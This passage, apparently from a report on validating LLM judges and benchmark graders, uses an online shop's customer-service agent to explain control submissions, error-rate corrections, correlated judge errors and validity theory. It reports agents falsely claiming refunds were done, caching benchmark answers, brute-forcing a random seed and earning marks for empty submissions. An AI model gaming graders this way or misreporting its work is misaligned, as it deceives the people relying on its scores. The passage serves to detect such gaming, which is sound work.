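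| Agents working towards a wrong grader | The tests or their protection | The task | The agent scores without doing the work | How often this happens on ordinary tasks |
| Training on random rewards | The information in the reward | The model, questions and settings | Scores can rise without that information | Whether a better reward measures the intended quality |

The designs that use worthless text, do-nothing agents and false reports test the grader itself, and they take little effort because nobody has to label the outputs. Experiments in which agents work or train towards a bad signal take the most effort, and their results depend on the agent as well as the grader. A team that uses scores only to compare finished agents still needs to test the grader, but it can skip the random rewards.

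### Submissions for a customer-service judge

Suppose an online shop uses an LLM judge to grade its customer-service agent. The judge reads the shop's policy, the conversation and a log of the agent's actions, then returns a pass or a fail. In one task, a customer wants a refund for one of the two items in an order and a new delivery address for the other. The shop could prepare five submissions for this task.

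| Submission | Content | Fault it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | The agent ends the conversation without replying | The judge passes inaction |
| Off-topic | A successful conversation with a different customer | The judge grades manners and ignores the request |
| Well-formed but false | The agent announces both changes, but the log contains neither | The judge relies on the closing message |
| Half-finished | The agent refunds the item but leaves the old address | The judge passes partial work |
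| Known good | The agent makes both changes and reports them accurately | The judge rejects good work |

The false submission matters most, because real agents produce it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* covers 9,876 customer-service conversations on τ²-bench. False claims of success made up 44 to 52% of failures in two of its settings, but only 3% in a third, where the simulated customer could check the result. The easiest way to make a false submission is to copy a known good conversation and delete the refund and the address change from the log. The two versions differ only in the logged actions, so a judge that passes both isn't checking the log.

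In *SAGE*, Khoury, Lin and Mishra (2026) planted subtler failures by altering an agent's reply and the booking record together. In one example, a customer asks for a booking in Oxford and the agent fluently confirms Cambridge. The failures fall into four classes: ignoring a detail the customer gave, asking for the wrong detail next, confirming too early, and recording a value nobody supplied. They also built a checker around the same four classes, which they acknowledge partly favours it. A shop can reduce that problem by having one person write the judge's prompt and another write the submissions.

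An agent that hands every customer to a human makes a useful sixth submission. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) points out that a support agent can lower its rate of made-up answers by answering less, asking more questions or handing customers over. A judge that looks only for false statements would pass an agent that only hands customers over.

The known good submissions should include unusual but valid solutions. If the shop's good examples all follow the standard procedure, a judge that rejects every other procedure will still score perfectly on them. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audited 150 runs that benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In 10.7% of the runs the grader had rejected acceptable work, and in another 4.7% the task was broken. Some of the good examples should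 also be correct refusals, so that a judge can't pass just by checking for a refund.

All of these submissions should enter the system at the same point as ordinary conversations, since the fault may lie between the judge and the final verdict. *Catching One in Five* describes a food-ordering agent whose judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. None of these notes affected the system's pass/fail verdict, which depended only on crashes and a few fixed checks. The rubric also had no category for cart or order-confirmation mistakes, so the judge filed 113 of its 114 notes on them under "brand voice". A test of the judge alone would have shown that it often detected the defects.

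### How many submissions, and what counts as a failure

Suppose the judge passes none of n submissions of one type. If its true pass rate for that type is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If none of 20 submissions pass, the true pass rate could still be as high as 14%. If none of 100 pass, the upper bound is 3%, and if none of 300 pass, it is 1%.

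The bound applies only to the type of submission the team tested. If the judge rejects all 75 submissions of each of the four worthless types in the table, the bound is 4% for each type. Pooling all 300 gives a bound of 1% for that mixture, but the judge could still pass 3% of the false reports. The submissions should also come from different tasks, because sending the same blank reply to one task 100 times mostly measures the judge's consistency.

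The shop should set its limits before it sees any verdicts, because afterwards it is easy to excuse each undeserved pass. It might, for example, tolerate a pass rate of at most 5% for each worthless type. With 100 submissions per type, the upper bound stays below 5% if at most one passes. Even a decent judge, with a true pass rate of 1% on all four types, would break this rule on at least one type about 70% of the time. With 300 submissions per type, the same limit allows eight passes, and that judge would almost always meet it. The larger sample takes more work but makes the result depend much less on luck.

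For the good submissions, the shop might require the judge to pass at least 85 out of 100. A judge that passes 90% of good work meets this requirement 96% of the time, and one that passes 75% meets it about 1% of the time. A judge that fails everything gets a perfect score on the worthless submissions but zero on the good ones.

If the judge breaks a limit and the shop rewrites the judge's prompt, the next round needs new submissions, because the old ones show only whether the rewrite fixed the known cases.

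### An independent measure of real conversations

Prepared submissions test the judge only on mistakes that somebody thought of. To learn how the judge handles the agent's own mistakes, the shop has to check a sample of real conversations without relying on the judge. For refunds, it can read the payment provider's records after the conversation ends, using an account that the agent can't access. If there was no refund, those records don't show whether the agent told the customer so or never answered, so a person should also read the conversation without seeing the judge's verdict. The shop should tell that person to assess whether the agent dealt with the request, since a conversation can be pleasant without solving the customer's problem.

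Two reasonable measures can disagree, so the shop has to choose between them in advance. In *Same Executions, Different Gaps*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) compared two web agents, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, on 300 tasks. Claude led by 10.67 percentage points according to human experts and by 0.67 points according to the benchmarks' automatic checks. The size of the lead also depended on the wording of the judge's question. Using the same records, one judge gave Claude a lead of 8.33 points when asked whether each agent had probably succeeded, and 1.33 points when asked whether the record supported success.

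Serious mistakes may be too rare for a small random sample to include enough of them. In Jarmak's example, 20 of 1,000 items have defects, so a random sample of 100 would contain about two. Missing one of those would cut the judge's measured detection rate from 100% to 50%. The shop can label extra conversations from groups where it expects trouble, then weight the results by the size of each group.

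### Correcting the score for the judge's errors

Once the shop knows the judge's error rates on real conversations, it can turn the pass-rate formula around to estimate the agent's true success rate:

q = (pass − FPR) / J.

For the lenient grader with FPR 0.6 and J 0.3, a pass rate of 0.66 gives q = (0.66 − 0.6) / 0.3 = 0.2. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee and colleagues adapt it to LLM judges.

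The FPR in this formula must be measured on the bad conversations the agent actually produces. The pass rate for blank replies can be used only if the agent mostly fails by saying nothing.

Dividing by J also magnifies errors. If the pass rate is off by 0.03, the estimate of q is off by 0.03 / 0.3 = 0.1. An error of 0.03 in the FPR shifts the estimate by about 0.08, but the same error in the TPR shifts it by only 0.02, because the TPR applies only to good conversations and this agent produces few of them. So for a weak agent, labeling bad conversations improves the estimate more than labeling good ones.

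Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected estimate, where n is the number of conversations that the judge scored and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled bad and good ones:

variance = [pass(1 − pass)/n + (1 − q)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + q² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / J².

The table applies this formula to an agent with q = 0.2, using 1,000 judged conversations plus 100 conversations labelled good and 100 labelled bad.

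| Judge | TPR | FPR | J | 95% margin of error in q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | ±0.07 |
| Lenient | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | ±0.28 |
| Barely informative | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | ±0.84 |
| Uninformative | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | undefined |

With the barely informative judge, the estimate could fall almost anywhere between 0 and 1, and the formula will often give impossible values such as a negative success rate. At J = 0 the formula divides by zero, so no correction is possible.

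Even the good judge isn't worth using here. If people labelled 200 random conversations and the shop used only those labels, the margin would be ±0.06. Lee and colleagues found something similar with real votes from Chatbot Arena, where none of the judges they examined was accurate enough for the corrected score to beat human labels alone on the same labelling budget. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough, so whether a judge helps depends on the task as well as the judge.

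### When the error rates differ between agents

The correction assumes that the error rates still hold for the agent under test. In the earlier example, the weaker agent's convincing bad patches raised the FPR from 0.6 to 0.8, so it scored 0.82 despite a true success rate of 0.2. Correcting its score with the old rates gives (0.82 − 0.6) / 0.3 = 0.73. The better agent scores 0.75, which is corrected to its true rate of 0.5. The correction therefore widens the weaker agent's false lead from 0.07 to 0.23.

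*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* tested how often a judge's error rates differ between agents in practice. On 155 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, each of the four judges had different error rates for agents built on GPT-4o and those built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One judge reversed a nine-point gap between them because it penalised a procedural habit that the benchmark's own check ignores. The study also compared successive versions of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. Correcting each new version's score with the old version's error rates raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The study treated the benchmark's tests as the truth, although they have faults of their own.

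Correcting each agent's score with its own error rates doesn't always help either. In one case from Wang and colleagues, the judge scored Qwen 6.50 points too low and Claude 5.83 too low, so the gap between them was off by only 0.67. After separate corrections, Qwen's score was 1.52 points too low and Claude's was 5.37 too high. Both scores were more accurate, but the error in the gap had grown to 6.89 points.

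Their alternative is to estimate the gap directly. A team picks 50 random tasks and has people label both agents' attempts at each. The judge scores both agents on every task. The estimate is then

gap = labelled gap in the sample + β × (judge's gap on all tasks − judge's gap in the sample),

where β is a weight fitted to the labelled pairs. Suppose agent A leads by 10 points according to the sample's labels and by 14 according to the judge, but the judge gives A a lead of only 8 over all the tasks. The sample evidently contained tasks that suited A. With β = 0.5, the estimate is 10 + 0.5 × (8 − 14) = 7 points. If the judge always favours A by the same amount, that bias cancels out.

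Measured against the human experts, this method reduced the mean squared error by 17 to 37% compared with using the 50 labelled pairs alone, which corresponds to intervals roughly 9 to 21% narrower. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* found intervals only 5% narrower with 80 labelled tasks. Both results suggest that the human labels provide most of the precision and the judge adds some.

The problem gets worse if the shop trains its agent on the judge's verdicts, or keeps revising the agent's instructions until the scores rise. The FPR can then rise, as it did in the "python" experiment, while the shop still uses last month's value. Even without training on the judge's verdicts, more capable agents may make less obvious mistakes. Across the 35 coding agents in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, the judges accepted failed patches from stronger agents more often than those from weaker ones. The shop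 therefore needs fresh labels from the current agent before each important decision.

### AISI's model of graders and agents

The UK's AI Security Institute offers a way to look for such differences in data that a team may already have. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, fit one statistical model to scores from several human and automated graders. In simplified form,

score tendency = average + grader effect + agent effect + effect of this grader on this agent.

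The grader effect measures how strict or lenient a grader is overall. The team usually wants to know the agent effect. The last term shows whether a grader favours a particular agent, such as one built on the same model family, which would ruin the comparison. The team can add terms for individual tasks or reply length. The model is Bayesian, so it returns a range of plausible values for each effect instead of a single number. It can also handle scores from 1 to 10, where the step from 3 to 4 may not mean the same as the step from 8 to 9.

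This is more useful than a single agreement statistic, as one example shows. Human and automated graders agree so poorly that the statistic is below zero. In the fitted model, most of this disagreement comes from a constant difference in strictness, and agreement is much higher after removing it. A team could therefore still use the automated judge to rank agents, even though the statistic alone might suggest that its scores are random and unusable for ranking.

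All these examples use simulated data, so they illustrate the method without showing how well it works on real judges. The model also uses human scores as the reference and, like kappa, can't reveal a weakness that never appears in the data. The shop could therefore include its prepared submissions as an extra "agent" and see whether any grader favours it.

### Why a second LLM judge may not help

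Adding a second LLM judge and accepting a conversation only if both pass it can make up for some of the first judge's errors. But LLMs learn from similar data and tend to make similar mistakes, so the second judge helps less than it would if their errors were independent. If each judge passes 5% of bad conversations and their errors are independent, both pass 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. At that correlation, two such judges would both pass about 1.2% of bad conversations, five times as many.

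For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges that would provide as much information is approximately

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

With ten judges and ρ = 0.21, the formula gives 3.5, as Hossain and colleagues report. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on the same 5.1% of items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole set. Adding judges never raises the result above 1/ρ, which is about 5 in the first case and less than 3 in the second.

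Choosing better judges, or judges from different suppliers, may not solve the problem of shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found stronger dependence between the errors of accurate frontier judges, including those from different companies. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored shared errors.

A different type of model may share the errors too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) had three LLMs grade 84 cases that a decision model, an alternative to LLM judges, had confidently got wrong. The LLMs repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. In some of these cases the reference label may be questionable and the models right, which is another reason to have a person look at them.

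A second judge is more useful if it has evidence that the first lacks. *JuryProbe* (2026) tests panels that check facts without a source, and sends their riskier "accept" decisions to a checker that can consult a source. The shop's equivalent is to check the payment records whenever the agent claims to have issued a refund. The shop should also run every prepared submission through both judges to see whether the second catches flaws that the first misses.

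### Where the money goes

Running the judge costs far less than collecting human labels. Khoury and colleagues report that a GPT-4.1 judge, which scored every turn six times, cost between $4.70 and $8.00 per 1,000 turns. The larger version of the shop's test has 1,200 worthless submissions and 100 good ones. If each had six turns, judging them all would cost about $37 to $62 at those prices. Checking 200 real conversations by hand at five minutes each takes almost 17 hours, and the shop has to repeat this as its agent changes.

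Ordinary code can reduce the cost of both. A script that compares the agent's claims with the payment records catches every false refund claim without an LLM. In *SAGE*, fixed rules and small language models settled 81 to 91% of the individual checks without paid calls. On planted failures from four sets of dialogues, the system did about as well as the best GPT-4.1 judge or better, although only one of its leads remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

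Inexpensive checks can also help decide which conversations people review. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, simple classifiers found four to eight times as many false claims of success as the best LLM judge for the same number of conversations reviewed. The shop would still need to include some random conversations in each review, because the classifiers can only find failures that resemble those in their training data.

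## What these tests do to the argument from score to quality

Suppose the online shop's judge passes 400 of 500 test conversations, and the shop concludes that its agent resolves 80% of requests. People who design exams and psychological tests use validity theory to study when a score justifies such a conclusion. The theory helps show what the shop can still conclude if the judge also passes a blank reply.

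### Validity belongs to a claim about a score

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argues that validity is a property of what people take the scores to mean, "not a property of the test or assessment as such." The same scores can therefore support one claim and not another.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions. They want more justification for treating the score as evidence of logical reasoning, partly because the problems also require reading comprehension. Even using the score to measure performance on these questions depends on the grader, and GPT-4o, used as a judge, accepted a blank space as the correct answer to 36% of them.

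Messick holds that two threats to validity are present in every assessment. One is construct-irrelevant variance, which is variation in scores caused by something the test isn't meant to measure. This fault gave fluent but shallow essays high marks from e-rater. It can make a test too easy, as when some pupils already know the passage in a reading exam, or too hard, as when weak readers fail an exam in another subject because they can't follow the questions. Graders of agents have both problems. Text that imitates a judge's form earns marks without answering the question, and a test that requires the function name `get_annotation` fails correct repairs that use another name.

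The other threat is construct underrepresentation, which means that a test leaves out part of what it should measure. The two login tests have this fault because they never try a correct password. SpecBench's visible tests have it too, because they check a program's features only one at a time. A team can fix this by adding checks, but extra checks don't help much against construct-irrelevant variance, where the team has to stop something irrelevant from influencing the score.

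### From a pass to a decision

In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) proposes setting out a claim as an argument that lists every inference and assumption between the responses and the final use. Cook and Hatala's (2016) guide for medical educators, *Validation of educational assessments*, explains the four inferences in his framework. The table applies them to the shop.

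| Inference | What the shop assumes | Controlled tests that attack it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | A pass means that the agent resolved the request | Worthless text, do-nothing agents, false reports, agents working towards a wrong grader |
| Generalisation | The agent would do as well on other test conversations of the same kind | Hidden tests, repeated attempts |
| Extrapolation | The agent does as well with real customers | Edited data, training on random rewards |
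| Decision | An 80% success rate justifies letting the agent work unsupervised | None |

Most of the controlled tests target the scoring inference, where an error can be large. For example, if the judge passes 95% of good conversations and 50% of bad ones, a pass rate of 80% means that the agent resolved (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.45 = 67% of the requests. That is a 13-point difference, while the margin of error from having only 500 conversations is about 3.5 percentage points.

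Meta's experiment with broken graders challenges the inference from score to quality indirectly. People often justify that inference by pointing out that stronger models get higher scores, but two of the broken graders also ranked the models correctly.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) gives three conditions that are together sufficient for generalisation. The test items must be independent of the models and drawn independently from the same distribution, and there must be enough of them. The shop would break the first condition if it tried 16 versions of the agent's prompt on the same 500 conversations and reported the best score. If every version really resolves 77% of requests and their results vary independently, the best one will score about 80% by luck, even with a perfect judge.

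A high score may not predict performance on new tasks, even when the grader is right about every test conversation. In the edited-data experiment, the Claude models answered 83% of the biology questions correctly without seeing the data. A grader would be right to mark those answers correct, but the marks are poor evidence that the models could analyse a new dataset with an unfamiliar answer. Training on random rewards showed a similar problem. It produced large gains on MATH-500 that mostly disappeared on the newer AIME questions.

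The silent agent's score on τ-bench counts against the scoring inference if the task included answering the customer. If it didn't, the score counts against extrapolation, because it is weak evidence of how the agent would treat real customers.

None of the controlled tests settles the decision. Cook and Hatala illustrate this with a blood test for prostate-specific antigen, which is highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because the level is often high in men without cancer, the results lead to unnecessary biopsies, and treating the cancers it finds often doesn't help the patient. The test is still useful for monitoring men after treatment. For the shop, a 20% failure rate may be acceptable if the agent hands those customers to a human, but not if it sends refunds to the wrong people.

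### What a passing blank reply refutes

A single worthless output that scores s or more disproves the claim that every output with a score of at least s has the intended quality. ComtradeBench's scorer gave 0.987 to a file of invented records, so a score of 0.987 doesn't guarantee that a file contains even one correct record.

The same reasoning applies to the total score on a benchmark. A silent agent passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, so an agent can score 38% without any ability to help airline customers. This result doesn't show whether an agent could score 54% without that ability.

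Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general form of an inference from benchmark scores as

M(F) ∧ A → I,

where M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for the additional assumptions, and I for the conclusion. If the scores and the assumptions are both right, the conclusion follows. A passing blank reply shows that one of the assumptions in A is false. It doesn't show that I is false, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. The shop's agent may really resolve 80% of requests, but the shop needs other evidence to say so.

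For the same reason, a blank reply that passes doesn't show that a particular agent's score was undeserved or that a ranking is wrong. The agents may never have sent a blank reply.

A grader that rejects every control has been shown to withstand only those controls. AlpacaEval's judge, for example, almost never preferred a constant reply that praised itself, but it usually preferred one that imitated the format of the judge's prompt. Cook and Hatala note more generally that evidence can support or refute a validity argument but never prove it. They add that "validated" means only that somebody has collected evidence, which may have been unfavourable.

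A rejection can still be evidence against a suspected fault, but only if a grader with that fault would probably have passed the control. Say the shop thinks there is a 30% chance that its judge ignores the log of the agent's actions. Such a judge would pass a false report 90% of the time, while one that reads the log would pass it 5% of the time. If the judge rejects one false report, Bayes' rule reduces the 30% to about 4%. Rejecting a blank reply would hardly change the 30%, because both kinds of judge would almost certainly reject it.

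### Keeping the ability necessary

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) turns these ideas into a requirement for agent benchmarks, which it calls protocol validity. Under this requirement, a score supports a claim about a capability only if the agent needs that capability to succeed in the evaluation. The protocol includes the agent's environment, the information it can get, the scoring rule, and the checks that the agent earned its score in the intended way. A benchmark with sound tasks and a sound metric can still fail because of another part of the protocol.

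One of the paper's constructed cases is a benchmark that ran an algorithm once to warm up and then timed it on the same inputs. An agent stored the answers during the warm-up, so the timed run only looked them up, which took about 0.009 milliseconds. Storing results for later use is an ordinary programming technique, and no rule prohibited it, but the score was useless as evidence that the agent had written a fast algorithm.

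In another case, an agent had to learn by trial and error which of several options gave the highest reward. The agent could see that the program had a setting for the seed, the starting value used to generate its random numbers. It tried about 200,000 seeds until it found one that reproduced the first round, then used that seed to choose the best option every time. Its code never opened a private file, so a reviewer looking for forbidden access would not have found any.

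The paper calls a score misleading only when three conditions hold: the protocol makes a shortcut available, the run benefits from it, and the grader gives credit for the result. An agent that reads a hidden file but doesn't use its contents has therefore not earned a misleading score, while full marks for an empty submission are misleading even though the agent had no strategy. Separating the conditions helps in choosing a repair, because better isolation can stop an agent from using a shortcut but won't stop a grader from accepting an empty file.

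A content-free submission that passes a task is the simplest proof that the benchmark lacks protocol validity for that task. A benchmark that rejects such submissions may still lack protocol validity, since neither of the two constructed cases involved an empty or meaningless output.

Another limitation of protocol validity is that it requires successful agents to have the ability being tested, but doesn't require agents with that ability to succeed. Zhu and colleagues' task validity requires both. A benchmark whose tests reject half of all correct repairs could satisfy protocol validity, even though its low scores would be poor evidence of low ability.

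Taken literally, the requirement is too strict for many benchmarks. An agent that guesses on questions with four options will be right about 25% of the time, so it does not need the ability to get a single answer right, though it may need it to score well above 25% over many questions. A team can therefore ask which scores an agent cannot reach without the ability. That threshold should be no lower than the scores of controls such as a guessing or silent agent.

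The requirement also depends on which capability the developers intended to test. Messick notes that skill in communicating mathematical ideas is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but relevant to a test of the broader ability that some teaching standards call mathematical power. The same goes for searching the web. The audit that found copied solutions in two thirds of passing Frontier Science runs counted those runs as misleading because the benchmark was meant to test independent analysis. A company that only wants answers, whatever their source, might consider the same runs successful. Freiesleben and Zezulka's procedure allows for this. Its last step is to narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports, so a team can sometimes correct its claim without changing the benchmark.

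### Do artificial failures matter?

How much it matters that a grader passes blank replies depends on how often the agent sends them, and no shop runs an agent that sends nothing else. The table compares two agents, each with 1,000 conversations. The judge passes 95% of good conversations, 5% of ordinary failures and every silent conversation.

| | Agent that is rarely silent | Agent that is often silent |
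|---|---|---|
| Requests resolved | 800 | 400 |
| Ordinary failures | 199 | 100 |
| Silent conversations | 1 | 500 |
| Pass rate | 77% | 89% |
| Undeserved share of passes | 1.4% | 57% |

The judge's flaw hardly affects the first agent's score. It accounts for most of the second agent's passes and puts that agent ahead of one that resolves twice as many requests.

The objection is therefore right about the first agent, but the shop can't tell from the score which situation it is in, so it has to look at real conversations. It can learn what to look for from the artificial control, where, unlike in real conversations, nobody has to decide whether the output is good. Worthless outputs also occur without anyone planning them. An agent on WildClawBench got full marks for an empty submission, and one of Zhao and colleagues' training runs collapsed into empty openers that its judge kept rewarding.

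No team can test every possible fault. Cook and Hatala recommend listing the assumptions behind a claim before collecting evidence, then testing the most questionable ones first. By that standard, a team checking a customer-service judge should test whether it catches false reports of completed refunds before testing how it handles random punctuation.

A second objection is that an imperfect grader can still rank agents. This is true, as the Meta experiment's nearly saturated but correctly ordered scores illustrate. A lenient grader can support the claim that agent A resolves more requests than agent B if it is equally lenient towards both, but the claim that agent A resolves 80% of requests would still need a correction for that leniency.

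Content-free submissions are a poor test of the comparison, because they don't show whether the grader treats the two agents differently. To find that out, the shop would need labelled failures from both. Even if the ranking is correct, the shop can use it to choose an agent, but not to decide whether the better one is good enough to work without supervision.

### Why evidence about a grader expires

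Messick calls validity "an evolving property" because it is always an open question whether scores mean the same thing for other people and in other settings. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* applies the same view to agents and recommends a new audit after any change to the tasks, agents, surrounding software or scorer. A stronger agent may find a shortcut that earlier agents missed. Replacing the tasks may not help, because the new ones can leak information in the same way.

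A flaw in a grader remains until someone fixes it, but a finding that no agent exploited the grader may not hold for later models. ComtradeBench's scorer, for example, never compares records with the true ones, so without a fix it will accept invented records from next year's agents too. When no agent has exploited a loophole, the current agents may not have found it, or may have found it and not used it. Either can change with the next model, and training on the grader's verdicts makes that more likely.

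A grader can also become less useful when only the group of agents changes. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences, and Cook and Hatala note that it is typically lower in groups whose members are more alike. If agents' true success rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and the scores have an error of 3 points, reliability is 10² / (10² + 3²) = 0.92. Among leading agents whose true rates have a standard deviation of only 2 points, the same error gives 2² / (2² + 3²) = 0.31. A team that validated its benchmark on a mix of weak and strong agents can't assume that it will tell the best ones apart.

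Cook and Hatala say that, strictly speaking, evidence applies only to the purpose, setting and group in which researchers collected it, but people can reuse it if they examine whether the differences matter. Without reuse, every new agent would make all earlier evidence worthless, and no claim could ever have enough support. Cook and Hatala also recommend higher standards for decisions with more serious consequences. A small change to an agent's greeting might justify rerunning a few controls, while a new underlying model with access to refunds calls for new human labels.

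### How often developers make the argument

Bean and colleagues examined how developers of language-model benchmarks support their claims. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and a keyword search reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini excluded most of the irrelevant ones, and 29 expert reviewers then selected 445 articles and answered the same questions about each.

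| Practice | Share of the 445 articles |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Presented evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used an LLM judge for at least some scoring | 17.1% |
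| Used exact matching for at least some scoring | 81.3% |

Of the articles that gave a definition, 47.8% used a contested one, as definitions of harmlessness are, so about 41% of all articles used a widely accepted one. The 53.4% figure for validity evidence is generous because it includes articles that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better. The reviewers recorded whether developers offered evidence, which doesn't establish that a benchmark is valid.

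The missing practices correspond to different inferences in Kane's framework. Readers can't tell how well a score generalises without statistical tests, and they mostly have to trust that it extrapolates when there is no comparison to a realistic setting. The choice of questions also matters, and 12.3% of the articles used only data that was easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of a competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score doesn't predict how a model will handle larger ones.

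The review has limits. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 articles and reached only moderate agreement, 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The sample omits benchmarks that companies release without peer review and predates many of the agent benchmarks discussed above. Exact matching was far more common in the sample than LLM judges, so the review provides little evidence about how well developers test those judges.

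Bean and colleagues end with eight recommendations, such as defining the target ability, checking for leaked questions and comparing models statistically. They also recommend studying models' mistakes, but an analysis of failed answers can easily miss worthless answers that passed. None of the recommendations includes grading a content-free submission. Zhu and colleagues' checklist fills this gap by requiring the score of a trivial agent.

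### Three accounts of what a benchmark measures

The contested definitions point to a deeper disagreement about what it means to measure an ability. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test's results. A thermometer meets this definition because temperature exists and changes in it make the reading rise or fall.

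On this causal account, some controlled tests measure validity almost directly, because they change an output's quality and record whether the score changes. ComtradeBench's rubric fails as a measure of correctness, because replacing the correct records with invented ones didn't change the score.

Messick and Kane focus on whether evidence justifies an interpretation. On their inferential account, ComtradeBench's rubric could still support a narrower claim, such as that an agent submits files in the required format. Critics object that this account covers too much. Cizek (2016), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that it uses "validity" for two incompatible concerns, support for what a score means and support for using it in a particular way. Shepard (2016) replies that a test's intended purpose always shapes its design, so researchers should evaluate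 validity for particular uses.

Separating the two questions helps the shop see what its payment records can't settle. The records can show that the agent resolves 80% of requests, but the shop also has to decide whether 80% is good enough before it lets the agent work alone.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, defends a third account, which the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl proposed in 1955. On this account, an ability gets its meaning from its place in a nomological network, which is a set of stated relations between that ability, other abilities and observable results. For instance, reasoning should go together with success at logic puzzles and at continuing number sequences, and be related to working memory. Researchers would specify these relations first, then design the tests and check whether the results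 fit.

Freiesleben considers the causal account too demanding for language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute. Researchers have found parts of models that handle specific tasks or concepts, such as addition or a particular landmark, but nothing comparable for reasoning as a whole. He finds the inferential account too thin, because it focuses on what people may conclude from a score and does little to help decide what "reasoning" means.

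Borsboom objects that few psychological terms have a place in a network that identifies them unambiguously. Freiesleben answers that psychologists can give the same person only a limited number of tests, whereas researchers can easily run a model on many more. Deciding where to get the network is harder. Freiesleben suggests starting with an established theory of human abilities, which keeps the word "reasoning" close to its usual meaning, but he accepts that abilities may be related differently in language models than in people.

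Some evidence also suggests that correlations between benchmarks can mislead. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) applied standard statistical models of human abilities to results from a public leaderboard. The dominant factor looked like a general ability but appeared to stand in for the size of the language models. Larger models tend to do better on everything, so two benchmarks can correlate strongly without measuring the same ability. When Kearns included size separately, the statistical model fitted the results better, and its ability estimates predicted scores on other benchmarks more accurately than an existing method based on scaling.

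If the judges on two benchmarks both reward confident prose, the scores will agree partly because of that shared flaw. Correlations between benchmark scores therefore can't replace controls that change quality while keeping style fixed.

The three accounts disagree most about broad abilities such as reasoning. The shop's claim is easier to support, because people can check whether a customer got a refund without a theory of what goes on inside the agent. If the shop claimed that its agent "understands customers", it would first have to explain what that means, and even a perfect record of refunds would not be enough to establish it. Freiesleben notes that Kane makes this distinction and considers networks necessary mainly for theoretical attributes. Freiesleben and Zezulka regard the causal and inferential accounts as complementary, because the causal account describes what a valid measurement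 is and the inferential account describes how to justify a conclusion from it.
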